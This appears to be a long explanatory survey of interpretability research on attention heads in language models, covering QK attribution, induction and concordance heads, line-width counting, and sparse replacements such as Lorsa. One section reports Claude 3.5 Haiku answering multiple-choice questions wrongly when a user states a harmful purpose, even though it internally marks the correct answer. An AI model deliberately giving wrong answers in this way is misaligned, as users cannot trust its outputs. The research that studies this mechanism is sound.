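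Draye and colleagues found that the sparse and original versions shared 40% to 50% of their most important heads on the "John and Mary" task and a task about comparing years. Individual connections matched much less. The researchers compared each sparse head's open connections with an equal number of the strongest connections in the corresponding original head and found an overlap of 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads.

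Some of this mismatch may have little to do with the computation. Heads in ordinary GPT-2 direct much of their attention to the marker at the start of the text, probably because the softmax forces them to attend somewhere even when they have no useful information to move. In the sparse model, this attention drops sharply after the first three layers and is close to zero from the sixth onward. Connections to the marker would therefore rank among the strongest in the original but be missing from the sparse version, which would lower the overlap. The comparison doesn't separate these connections from ones that move information.

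Draye and colleagues accept that the circuits differ. They say their goal was to get models whose computation is simpler to begin with, not to preserve the original circuits. The objection no longer applies if a developer is willing to use the sparse model in place of the original, because the explanation then concerns the model in use. The sparse model has a slightly higher loss and requires one or two weeks of training at these sizes.

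A sparse circuit is at most a hypothesis about a model that is already in use. A researcher could test it by blocking the same heads in the original model and checking whether the answer changes, but the overlap figures don't include such a test. This objection doesn't apply to head loadings, because they use the original model's own heads and attention patterns.

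## Circuits that appear once attention is explained

For the acronym prompt, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", attribution with frozen attention still explains most of the answer, "DAG", through paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features that respond to being inside an acronym, or to an "N" at the start of one, also raise the logit for "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues tested the three paths by reversing the activations of one group of features at a time. Reversing the features for a word suppressed the features for its initial. Reversing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened the features that promote "DA".

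The prompt already contains the "N", so the model has to skip "National" and continue from the next word. "National" may help with this by steering attention, which would explain why it barely appears in the graph. The interventions could not test this because they kept the attention patterns fixed. A better test would suppress "National" and let the patterns change, or expand the attention scores of the heads that attend to "Digital" and look for features that depend on "National". Kamath and colleagues did not return to this prompt when they introduced QK attribution, so it is still a conjecture that "National" acts through attention.

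The frozen graph omits much more on the prompts chosen for Claude 3.5 Haiku. On some, it omits the rule that matches one place in the text with another. On others, it omits how the model chose among several candidates, or a comparison that determined the answer.

### Matching a word with an earlier one

Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The frozen graph has a strong edge from "Sally" features at the first "Sally" directly to the logit for "Sally". This edge shows that the name came from its earlier occurrence, but not why the model attended to that word rather than another.

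Researchers call this behavior *induction*. After a text has contained A followed by B, the model predicts B when A appears again. Elhage and colleagues had already explained it in two-layer attention-only models by reading the QK circuits, so Ameisen and colleagues conceded that their graph could be seen as a step backward. The mechanism moves information in two steps. Heads at the first "Sally" copy the information that the previous token was "Aunt". Heads at the second "Aunt" can then use this to find "Sally" and copy the name.

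Kamath and colleagues found both steps in Haiku. Many edges run from the first "Aunt" to the first "Sally", and most of them connect an "Aunt" feature to a feature for "the last token was Aunt". Using head loadings, they found that the same subset of heads carries nearly all the strong edges. The attention score in these heads comes mainly from first-name features at the query position and features for titles that precede names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", at the key position.

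Position must matter in addition to this match, because in a text with several titled names, a first name would match every earlier title but should attend to the nearest one. Kamath and colleagues left the contribution of position for later work.

For the second step, they traced back from the "Sally" logit and from features that promote "Sally". A small set of heads carries the edges from the first "Sally" to the second "Aunt". These heads' QK attributions combine a general preference for names with a more specific one for names of aunts and uncles.

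To test this, Kamath and colleagues selected the heads with high loadings between the two tokens, roughly 3% to 10% of those in the model. They changed the strength of the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the key input to those heads, so the information the heads could copy from "Sally" stayed the same. Removing the features from the key side stopped the induction completely, and the model predicted generic names for aunts instead. The change could affect the output only by altering where the heads attended, so this is much stronger evidence about attention than an intervention with fixed patterns.

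The researchers suspect that they had to alter so many heads because other heads compensate. When one head stops attending to "Sally", a head in a later layer may start to do so. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they got the same effect by altering fewer than half as many. More than half of the original set was therefore needed only because the other heads' patterns could change.

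Head loadings can't reveal this kind of reserve, because a head that didn't attend to "Sally" in the original run has a loading near zero. They can show heads that shared the work in that run, and ordinary models have many of these, as Draye and colleagues found in GPT-2. An analyst who disables one head and sees no change can't tell from that alone whether the head was unimportant, shared its work with others, or was replaced by another.

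Several matches can also contribute to one score. If the aunt in the prompt is "Aunt Mary Sue" and the text ends with "Aunt Mary", Haiku continues with "Sue". A query feature for "Mary" matches a key feature for the token after "Mary", as in textbook induction. Independently, features for names of aunts and uncles match at the two positions. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with the name of an aunt, contribute little. The query bias also raises the score of any key with general name features, so these heads tend to attend to names even without a specific match. Kamath and colleagues call even this account a dramatic oversimplification because other interactions also contribute.

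Induction heads can also match words that aren't identical. Luger and colleagues examined another Haiku head on a poem in which one line ended with "dream" and a later one with "gleam". From the second token of "gleam", the head attended to the line break after "dream". The main query feature was for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the main key feature was for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then copied the line break, as it would in an ordinary induction head, so the flexibility is entirely in the QK circuit. Other heads match words across languages, words with opposite meanings, or the first items of two lists. Early-layer induction heads in Haiku mostly match identical tokens, while middle-layer heads more often make looser matches.

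*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) also finds matching rules in the QK circuits of two open models, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. Parts of these circuits match items by category, and other parts match entities that the text has linked together.

### Directing a head that reverses meanings

Given the prompt `Le contraire de "petit" est "` ("The opposite of 'small' is '"), Haiku supplies "grand" ("big"). The frozen graph has edges from features for "small" to features for "large". Anthropic's researchers had suspected that *opposite heads*, whose OV circuits reverse the meaning of their input, carry these edges. *Antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* finds such heads in other models of various sizes and architectures, with OV circuits that map "hot" to "cold" and "north" to "south".

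A suitable OV circuit explains how a head could produce an opposite, but not why it does so here, since "petit" also appears in many texts where its opposite would be wrong. Kamath and colleagues found that a limited group of heads carries the edges from "small" to "large", and that features for "opposite" at the query position and for adjectives at the key position help determine where these heads attend.

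Inhibiting the "opposite" features on the query side made "grand" much less likely, and the model instead predicted "petit" itself or near-synonyms such as "peu" and "faible". Inhibiting the adjective features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect. These errors suggest that the model still had the meaning of "petit" but no longer reversed it. This would happen if the affected heads perform the reversal while other paths carry the original meaning to the end of the prompt.

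### Choosing among the options

Kamath and colleagues also asked Haiku in what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and it answered "B". In the graph with frozen attention patterns, features for "B" at the letter itself and a feature for the tokens that follow "(B)" raise the logit for "B". This graph doesn't show why Haiku chose B, because it would fit almost any reason for preferring that option.

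Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed three "correct answer" features that were active on the right option and affected the output. They proposed that the model copies the letter "B" onto the tokens of "1945" and marks those tokens as correct. The last token of the prompt would then attend to the mark and retrieve the letter. They also considered that a shared label might instead bind "B" to "1945", which could let the last token attend directly to the letter.

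The QK attributions supported the idea that the mark plays a role. A fairly small group of heads carries the edges from option B, and "correct answer" features on the key side raise these heads' attention scores in two ways. The features interact with the query bias, which gives the heads some tendency to attend to correct answers in any context. They also interact with query features that are active when the model must answer a multiple-choice question, which strengthens the tendency on prompts like this one.

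Kamath and colleagues then changed the "correct answer" features on the key side. They reduced these features on the tokens of option B, and in further runs also increased them on option A or C. The model's answer changed with the features, as the proposed mechanism predicts.

This explains how the model finds the option it has marked as correct, but not how it knows that 1945 is correct. In the graph, the mark appears to come from features for 1945 as the end of the war, combined with features for "end of World War 2" at the relevant words in the question. Kamath and colleagues could not trace the connection between these positions further because error nodes obscured the inputs.

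#### When the heads select the wrong option

A preliminary follow-up in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) studied how Haiku answers multiple-choice questions when the user states a harmful purpose. Haiku answered all 129 questions correctly without such a statement. When one was added, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

The model usually still marked the right answer, with the "correct answer" feature more active on the correct option in about 93% of cases. But the heads that normally select the marked option often attended more to the wrong one. This ruled out the possibility that the heads selected the correct option and a later layer reversed the selection.

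QK attribution revealed a competing interaction in which a query feature associated with refusing a request and offering an alternative combined with key features for harmful content to lower the attention score. In one of these heads, the interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random feature pairs. The same refusal feature had almost no interaction with the "correct answer" features, so it added a separate negative contribution rather than canceling the mark on the correct option.

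Weakening this one refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%, and doing so only in the query inputs of selected heads worked equally well. On the key side, weakening the harm feature on the correct option did not reliably restore the right answer, but strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. The second result is consistent with how softmax works, since lowering a competitor's score also shifts attention toward the correct option. The researchers suggest that weakening the harm feature may have failed because several features carry information about harm. Error terms also interact with the refusal feature, so the list of features is incomplete.

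#### Placing the question after the options

A "correct answer" mark can't account for every multiple-choice prompt. If the options come before the question, the model can't mark the option "1945" as correct at that token, because no attention head there can attend to the later question.

*Correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* used this fact to test Llama 3 models. The instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter model answered 98.6% of a set of easy science questions correctly when the question came first, and 91.8% when it came last. The author then ranked heads by how much their outputs directly contributed to the right answer, and kept the top heads that together supplied 80% of the effect. In three combinations of model and question type, the models relied on nearly the same heads whether the question came first or last, and the most important heads had the same ranking.

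These results show that Llama has another way to select an answer, and make it doubtful that it relies mainly on the mark. The steering experiments suggest that Haiku does use the mark on prompts where it is available, and these results don't show otherwise. The same heads might also match a mark on the option when the question comes first, and match the option's content with what the question asks for when the question comes last. QK attributions for both orders could show whether they do, but a list of heads can't. The list also leaves out heads that affect the answer only through later components.

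### When the match is the comparison

In the cases so far, the QK circuit selects a position and the OV circuit retrieves useful information from it. Kamath and colleagues also found heads that convey the answer by whether they attend. They asked Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" It answered "Yes", and it answered "No" when they replaced "yellow" with "red".

In the frozen graph for the yellow version, "Yes" traces back to a feature for plausible properties of things. In the red version, "No" traces back to a feature for discordant statements. Both features receive strong inputs from the token "banana", including banana features and general features for nouns. The inputs vary a little, but the differences don't explain why they lead to "plausible" in one case and "discordant" in the other.

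The head loadings did differ. One group, which Kamath and colleagues call *concordance heads*, carries the edges in the yellow version, while *discordance heads* carry them in the red one. Both groups attend from the color to "banana". The effect of the match on their attention scores is opposite:

| Color at the query position | Concordance heads | Discordance heads | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Score rises | Score falls | Yes |
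| Red | Score falls | Score rises | No |

The concordance heads' OV circuits turn information from "banana" into the feature for a plausible property, while the discordance heads' OV circuits turn similar information into the feature for a discordant statement. The color influences the result by determining which heads attend to "banana", but the information these heads move comes from "banana". A frozen graph therefore attributes none of this influence to the color feature.

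To test the account, Kamath and colleagues strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one in the query inputs to both groups of heads in the yellow version. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No" even when the intervention was moderate. Increasing the output of just one head of the appropriate type could also reverse the answer, and doing so for several heads together had a stronger effect.

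Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads required a larger intervention than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, and that every aspect has to fit for the statement to be accepted, while one clear mismatch is enough to reject it. A person can similarly reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 because the answer is far too large, without working out the product. The difference in intervention strength is consistent with this idea, but Kamath and colleagues didn't identify separate aspects that the individual heads check.

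The researchers had expected the model to retrieve "yellow" as the color of a banana and then compare it with the color in the question. They found no clear evidence of that intermediate answer, but it could be hidden in the error nodes, so its absence from the graph is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. The intervention is stronger evidence because changing the features that enter the match reversed the answer. This shows that the match can determine the answer, though other mechanisms may also contribute.

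Some of the same heads appear to check arithmetic. Haiku answers "Yes" to "18+5=23?" and "No" when 6 replaces 5. The heads attend from "23" to the number being added. The query at "23" includes a feature for numbers spaced 5 apart, as in the sequence 18, 23, 28. This feature interacts with "5" at the key position, raising the attention scores of the concordance heads and lowering those of the discordance heads. With "6", these effects reverse.

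Here too, Kamath and colleagues saw no clear sign that the model first calculates 23 or 24 and then compares it with the stated result. The model seems to detect that a step from 18 to 23 requires a 5. They report attention patterns and attributions for this example, but no intervention like the one on the banana prompt, so the causal evidence is weaker.

The heads' weights provide some evidence that they play a general role. The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ tend to be positive for concordance heads and negative for discordance heads. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a direction that it otherwise leaves unchanged. If the same such direction is present at both positions, a positive eigenvalue raises the attention score and a negative one lowers it. This matches how the two groups behave, and it doesn't rely on a learned dictionary. It doesn't establish which kinds of facts the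 heads can check, which Kamath and colleagues consider an open question.

#### A head that attends to the odd one out

Another head also responds to a mismatch. It often attends between places, people and teams, but from "Madrid" it attends to Messi rather than Modrić, who played for Real Madrid. Luger and colleagues tested the head on 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country when only four did. From the country's name, the head attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others 98% of the time.

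After the average is subtracted from each set of vectors, the head's query vector for a country has an average cosine similarity of −0.47 with the key vectors for its own cities, and close to zero with those for cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have a similarity of 0.17. The query and key matrices therefore turn a positive relation into a negative one, which suppresses attention to members of the same set.

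This also explains why, in the text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a". An earlier head had written Zambian features at "a". Replacing Ivory Coast with Zambia reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. Replacing it with each of the other 51 African countries gave a median of 0.27. This supports the rule, but the large difference between 0.87 and the median suggests that the country mismatch isn't the only influence on the score. Some of the texts where the head is most active have nothing to do with places, so Luger and colleagues think they have isolated only part of its behavior.

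### Comparing a character count with a line width

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) provides the most detailed case. It examines how Haiku predicts when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The model receives only tokens, with no image of the page, so it has to count the characters in the current line, infer the maximum line length from earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit.

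In the main example, the text wraps at 50 characters, and the current line, which ends with "atomic number 13, also called", is 42 characters long. The expected word is "aluminum", which needs ten more characters including the space before it and the period after it, so Haiku predicts a line break. If the atomic number is 50, the expected word is "tin", which fits, and Haiku writes it.

The first attribution graph had edges from the previous line break to features that predict a new one. As in the "Sally" graph, these edges identified the source but not the reason for attending to it. In QK attribution, the strongest key feature indicated that the previous line was 40 to 60 characters long. The strongest query feature indicated that the current line was 35 to 50 characters long, so the head was comparing the two lengths.

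Several overlapping features were often active for each length, so Gurnee and colleagues looked for a simpler description. They found that the model represents the character count as a position on a curve. Ten features divide this curve into overlapping ranges, and the curve lies mostly in a six-dimensional subspace of the residual stream. At the line breaks, the model represents the line width on a similar curve.

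#### How a dot product detects the end of a line

A *boundary head* uses its query and key matrices to rotate one curve relative to the other. In a simplified version, each curve is a circle, and each additional character moves the position around it by an angle $\theta$. For a line with $i$ characters so far and a width of $w$, a head with offset $\delta$ produces the score

$$s = \cos\big(\theta\,(w-i-\delta)\big)$$

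The score is highest when the number of characters remaining, $w-i$, equals $\delta$, whatever the width of the line. If each count were represented as a multiple of one direction, a dot product could only multiply the two counts together. The product would keep growing as the line got longer, with no peak near the end.

One head can't provide a precise estimate, because its score is the same on either side of its peak. The following values use an angle of 3 degrees per character:

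| Characters remaining | Head with offset 11 | Head with offset 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 11 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 17 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| 30 | 0.54 | 0.26 |

The head with an offset of 11 gives the same score for 5 and 17 characters remaining, while the other head distinguishes them. Haiku's real boundary heads occur in several layers, usually in groups of about three per layer with different offsets. Gurnee and colleagues found that one of the real heads would not separate 5 from 17, but the sum of three heads' outputs separates values across the relevant range.

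In the residual stream, the cosine similarity between the direction for a character count and the direction for a line width never exceeded about 0.25. After the boundary head's query and key matrices mapped these directions into its query-key space, the similarity reached nearly 1 when the count was slightly below the width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern. This is direct evidence that the boundary head's QK circuit compares the count with the width.

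#### Testing the count

Gurnee and colleagues removed the part of the residual stream that represents the character count. The model's predictions became much worse where the next token should have been a line break, but changed little elsewhere. Replacing the representation of 42 characters with that of another count also changed whether the model broke the line. Intervening on the number of characters remaining had similar effects. These experiments support the proposed sequence of quantities, but they alter the counts themselves, not only how the QK circuit uses them.

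The counting heads normally attend from one line break to the previous one, but in other texts they sometimes attend to "@@", a marker in the output of programs that compare versions of a file. As a further test, Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the length of its lines. The heads then divided their attention between the marker and the previous line break, and the model no longer reliably predicted the new line.

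They repeated the test with 180 pairs of characters. The line break originally had a probability of 0.79, and most pairs had a moderate effect that left it the most likely prediction. A few, mainly those related to code or separators, disrupted the prediction substantially. Pairs that drew more attention from the important heads tended to reduce the probability of a line break more. This correlation supports a role for attention, but an inserted pair could also affect the prediction in other ways.

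The researchers had first tried to find this mechanism by training probes and replacing activations, without using the graph. They made little progress, partly because they didn't know to separate the line width from the character count. They learned which quantities to look for from the features and QK attributions, and the curves then gave a shorter description than a list of feature pairs. They did not work out how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one width, or how it handles documents in which the width changes. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* has since applied the same setup to open models and found that size alone doesn't determine how well a model predicts line breaks.

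### The same heads on other prompts

A head may play different roles on different prompts, so Luger and colleagues re-examined two of the heads from these studies across ordinary text, with different results.

The first example was the line-width head, which also attends within years and long words. When Luger and colleagues plotted its query, key and output vectors along the directions in which they varied most, the three behaviors formed separate clusters. They also found that the features most similar to one of the year features under the QK circuit all concerned years. The head seems to perform several unrelated tasks, so its role in a line-breaking graph doesn't predict its role elsewhere.

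The other head was one of those that select the answer to a multiple-choice question. The texts that activated it most contained no such questions. It also helped classify the sentiment of a text and continue a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, the query indicated that the model was about to produce some relevant content, the key marked where that content was, and the OV circuit copied it.

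Different features supplied the match in each context, but the head's key matrix maps many of them to similar vectors. Features that are nearly orthogonal to "correct answer" in the residual stream become close to it after this mapping. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one general behavior, with multiple choice as a special case. They base this on a handful of examples and don't yet have a description precise enough to test on every text. If they are right, the head could select an option using something other than a "correct answer" mark. Llama's heads may work this way with the question in either position.

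## Replacing attention layers with sparse units

QK attribution explains the attention of one head at a time. When several heads work together, as Kamath and colleagues found on the "Aunt Sally" prompt, an analyst has to combine the explanations for each head. Transcoders address a similar problem with MLP neurons by replacing them with sparse features, and researchers have since tried to replace attention heads in the same way.

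### When heads share a behavior

*Attention superposition* is the hypothesis that one attention behavior can involve several heads, and that one head can take part in several behaviors. If it is true, QK attributions for a single head can be misleading.

In a hypothetical example, two heads together copy a capitalization feature from a name but not from a month, even though both are capitalized. Head 1's OV circuit adds the feature to the residual stream, and head 2's OV circuit subtracts it.

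| Token | Feature at the token | Head 1's attention | Head 2's attention | Net contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Month | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 |
| Comma | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Expanding head 1's score for the month would correctly show why that head attends to the month, but this attention has no effect on the result. Expanding its score for the name would not show that the behavior depends on head 2.

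He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, collected several early signs that real heads overlap like this. "Successor" heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday", also copy words and complete acronyms. An attempt to interpret every head in GPT-2 failed for more than 90% of them. SAEs trained on attention outputs found features that several heads contribute to. In a toy model, five attention behaviors fitted into two heads. The toy model shows that heads can share behaviors, but not that they do in trained language models. The failures in GPT-2 are also weak evidence, because a head may do one thing that nobody has yet described well.

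Anthropic's interpretability team looked for superposition in an 18-layer research model. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Progress on Attention*, describe the results as preliminary, like those a colleague might present at a lab meeting. They tried four main designs:

| Design | Input | What training learns | Attention pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-output SAE | An attention layer's output at one token | Features that reconstruct the output | Absent from the design |
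| Multi-token transcoder | The residual stream at every token | Features, and how much each one uses each head | A combination of the original heads' patterns |
| Attention replacement layer | The residual stream at every token | Many simple heads | The output of new QK circuits |
| QK diagonalization | The query and key vectors of one or more heads | Matched query and key features | A reconstruction from the features' scores |

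Attention-output SAEs and multi-token transcoders take the original model's attention as given, so they can't explain why the model attends to a token. An attention replacement layer or QK diagonalization could in principle do so.

### Multi-token transcoders

Unlike an ordinary transcoder, a multi-token transcoder can move its features between tokens. For each feature, it learns an encoder vector, a decoder vector and a weight for every head in the layer. It uses these weights to combine the heads' patterns into one pattern for the feature:

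$$z_q = \sum_k\Big(\lambda_0\,\delta_{qk} + \sum_h \lambda_h A^h_{qk}\Big)\,a_k$$

Here $a_k$ is the feature's activation at key position $k$, $\lambda_h$ is its weight for head $h$, and $z_q$ is the amount that arrives at query position $q$. The symbol $\delta_{qk}$ is 1 if the two positions are the same and 0 otherwise, so a feature with a large $\lambda_0$ acts at its own position, like an ordinary transcoder feature. In the example with the name and the month, weights of 1 and −1 would let one feature represent the whole behavior.

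Jermyn and colleagues call the weights a head loading vector. These weights are the same for every text, whereas the head loadings of a graph edge depend on the prompt.

Researchers trained multi-token transcoders with 100,000 features. One feature attends to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a list of 1s. Another follows negative sentiment that the text is about to negate, and its value changes from positive to negative at the reversal. Induction features mainly use the known induction heads, and several of these features often have nearly the same head weights. Many features attend positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. The researchers don't know what this does, though it may detect changes between tokens.

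To test for superposition, Jermyn and colleagues trained another version in which each feature could use only one head. At the same reconstruction error, it usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features also looked worse, and more often connected tokens with no apparent relation. The unrestricted version had a built-in advantage because it could always use a single head where that worked best, so the evidence is the size of the gap and the quality of the features. They considered it moderate support for superposition. A ratio for the whole dictionary doesn't show how many features need more than one head.

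The researchers also tested whether features learned without regard to attention describe information movement equally well. They trained an SAE as usual, then trained a separate decoder to move each of its features through one head. This method did somewhat better than the single-head multi-token transcoder when very few features were active and the error was high. Elsewhere it did about as well or substantially worse, and its features were much harder to interpret. Where information moves therefore seems to be linked to what moves. This may be a weakness of QK attribution, because its SAEs learned their features from the residual stream without regard to attention.

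Features with similar head weights have similar attention patterns, so they differ mainly in what they move. Jermyn and colleagues grouped such features together, expecting small groups for narrow associations and large groups for induction, which can copy many kinds of information. Instead, the group sizes followed a smooth power law, with no division between narrow and broad behaviors. They got the same result when they grouped features from SAEs trained on the value vectors of two layers.

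The researchers also trained value SAEs on layers 4 and 10, which they chose for their clear induction heads. They trained one SAE on each layer's value vectors and a third on both sets together. At the same error, the joint SAE needed about half as many active features as the separate SAEs combined. The researchers see this as significant evidence that attention representations span layers. But heads compute value vectors from the residual stream, where many features persist from layer 4 to layer 10. A joint SAE could save features by describing this content once, even if the heads in the two layers use it for unrelated purposes.

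### Attention outputs as graph nodes

Attention-output SAEs are easier to train, since they need only one token's activations at a time. Jermyn and colleagues combined them with cross-layer transcoders in attribution graphs, where they act as checkpoints, giving each step through attention a layer, a token position and a feature that a person can inspect.

The extra nodes made the graphs moderately easier to interpret, but less so than the researchers had expected. The new features often resembled ones already in the graph or were easy to guess from them. The new features also leave out much of what a multi-token transcoder records. Different heads may contribute to the same feature on different prompts, and the feature's activations show where the information arrived but not where it came from.

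### A layer with many simple heads

In an attention replacement layer, every unit is a complete attention head with its own QK and OV circuits. The layer has many more heads than the original and learns to reproduce the original layer's output. To keep each head simple, Jermyn and colleagues added a penalty based on the *nuclear norm*, the sum of a matrix's singular values. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors in different directions, so a matrix that acts on few directions tends to have a small nuclear norm. Their preferred penalty for one head is

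$$\Big(\lVert W_{QK}\rVert_{*}\,\lVert W_{OV}\rVert_{*}\Big)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac12 < \beta < 1$$

The exponent $\beta$ is between ½ and 1 so that splitting unrelated tasks across heads lowers the penalty, while splitting an induction head raises it. Suppose every nonzero singular value is 1. If one head handles two unrelated word associations, each needing one QK direction and one OV direction, its penalty is $(2\times2)^\beta$. Two separate heads have a total penalty of 2, which is lower if $\beta$ is above ½. An induction head that uses $N$ directions to match tokens and $M$ directions to copy information has a penalty of $(NM)^\beta$. Dividing it into a separate head for every combination of directions would give a total penalty of $NM$, which is higher if $\beta$ is below 1.

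Some of the trained heads implemented single associations, and others appeared to perform induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. The design had many settings to tune, was hard to run efficiently with many heads, and had no clear measure for comparing versions. Jermyn and colleagues think it could probably work, but they put it aside in favor of simpler experiments.

### QK diagonalization

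QK attribution can produce 10,000 feature pairs for a single score. QK diagonalization tries to avoid this by giving every query feature exactly one partner. If $u_i(q)$ is the activation of query feature $i$ and $v_i(k)$ is the activation of its partner at the key, the reconstructed score is

$$\hat s_{qk} = \sum_i u_i(q)\,v_i(k)$$

With 20 active pairs, the score has 20 terms. Training applies a softmax to the scores and compares the result with the original head's attention pattern. Penalties on the activations keep most features inactive. A variant covers all the heads in a layer at once and learns how much each pair contributes to each head.

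Each pair in the formula is a *rank-1* unit, because it reads one direction from the query vector and one from the key vector. An ordinary head's score is already a sum of 64 such units if its query and key vectors have 64 entries, because the dot product multiplies the entries in pairs and adds the results. A new decomposition is useful only if it needs far fewer than 64 active units. Jermyn and colleagues had trouble getting the normalized error down to about 0.25 with a reasonably small number of active units.

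In almost every variation, removing all but about a thousand induction features barely changed the error, and adding more units didn't reduce it. In the single-head experiments, the other features were usually inactive on every text. In the version for a whole layer, many stayed active but canceled each other out, with half raising the scores and half lowering them. The researchers found this puzzling because the penalties should have discouraged features that accomplish nothing.

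The induction features were often easy to interpret. One matched surnames, another syllables that start with C or K, and another words for directions. But the failure to improve with size suggests either a problem with training or a limit on what rank-1 units can represent. The researchers suspected a limit, so they turned to units that read several directions from each vector. In ordinary induction, for example, a head that matches any repeated word has to compare many possible current tokens with many possible previous tokens. This takes either many rank-1 units or one unit of higher rank.

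### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

*Low-Rank Sparse Attention* (Lorsa), by He and colleagues, simplifies only part of each attention head. Like an attention replacement layer, Lorsa takes the same input as the original attention layer and learns to predict its output with many small heads. Each head has a simplified OV circuit but keeps its QK circuit at full dimension. The paper calls these Lorsa heads, though "units" avoids confusion with the model's own heads.

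Each unit $i$ has a value vector $w_v^i$ that reads one direction from the stream and an output vector $w_o^i$ that writes one direction back. Its activation at query position $q$ is

$$z_q^i = \sum_k A^{g(i)}_{qk}\,(w_v^i\cdot x_k)$$

where $g(i)$ is the QK circuit that the unit uses. At every token, Lorsa keeps the $K$ units with the largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The output is the sum of the remaining units' output vectors, each multiplied by its activation.

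A full QK circuit for every unit would require too many parameters, so groups of units share one. He and colleagues trained Lorsa on every layer of two open models:

| Per layer | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa units | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate Lorsa QK circuits | 96 | 256 |
| Units that share each circuit | 64 | 128 |
| Active units per token | 64 | 128 |
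| Original attention parameters | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Lorsa parameters | 18 million | 512 million |

Sharing a 64-dimensional QK circuit among 64 units takes as many parameters as giving each unit its own one-dimensional circuit. With the number of parameters held equal, accuracy dropped severely once the QK dimension fell below that of the original heads. This is consistent with the trouble Jermyn and colleagues had with rank-1 units. Accuracy also fell when Lorsa had fewer separate QK circuits than the original layer had heads.

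Lorsa learns QK circuits that differ from the original ones. In a test on Pythia-160M, it left 11.3% of the variance in the attention output unexplained when its QK weights started from random values, 11.2% when they started from the original weights and could change, and 12.4% when they stayed fixed at the original weights. Learning new QK circuits therefore reduced the unexplained variance by only about one percentage point, so most of Lorsa's accuracy doesn't depend on a better account of where the model attends.

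#### What the units do

One unit in Pythia-160M predicts repeated uses of "you". Its attention pattern depends mainly on query features for the current token, such as "thank" or "do", and on key features for a "you" that follows the same token. The unit reads the "you" at the key position and raises the logits of "you" and its variants. It draws about equally on two of the original heads. He and colleagues measured how much each original head contributes to induction in general, and one of these two scored 4.00 while the other scored 0.62. Studying only the stronger head would therefore miss about half of this unit.

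In Llama-3.1-8B, three units move information about each number in "36+62=" to the last token. For the first number, one unit responds to values from 27 to 43, another to last digits of 4, 5 or 6, and the third to last digits of 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. For the second number, the units respond to values from 55 to 99, values from 38 to 63, and a last digit of 2, which leaves only 62.

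To identify the features that direct a unit's attention, He and colleagues remove one feature from the query or key input, recompute the pattern and measure how much it changes. Recomputing the softmax avoids the errors that come from using gradients when it is saturated. But they record the largest change over a million tokens, so a single unusual text can make a feature rank highly.

In another test, GPT-4o described Lorsa units and attention-output SAE features in Pythia-160M from examples, then used its descriptions to predict activations, or the contributions of earlier tokens, in other texts. Lorsa scored significantly higher in 6 of 24 comparisons and significantly lower in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. Lorsa units therefore seem about as interpretable as the SAE features. The test covers what activates a unit and which tokens contribute, but not why the unit attends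 to those tokens.

He and colleagues published a later version at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. It adds units that perform induction on characters within tokens instead of on whole tokens.

#### How many units involve several heads

For every unit in Pythia-160M, He and colleagues estimated how much each original head contributed, and counted the fewest heads needed to exceed 90% of the total:

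| Original heads needed | Share of Lorsa units |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 1/2 |
| 2 | about 1/4 |
| 3 | about 1/8 |
| More than 3 | about 1/8 |

By this count, about half of the units involve more than one head. He and colleagues put the share at about 25% in their main text, but that matches only the share of units that need three or more heads. Either figure supports attention superposition if the units correspond to real behaviors of the model. Sparse training could also produce a unit that combines parts of several behaviors, and it would need several heads for that reason instead.

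#### Shared QK circuits and missing variance

A group of Lorsa units with the same QK circuit is almost the same as one ordinary head that can write in only a few directions at a time. The units in a group often have related functions, but in some groups they have no clear connection. One QK circuit may therefore still serve several unrelated behaviors, which is the problem Lorsa was meant to solve. He and colleagues acknowledge that sharing QK circuits raises doubts about whether each unit can be understood by itself.

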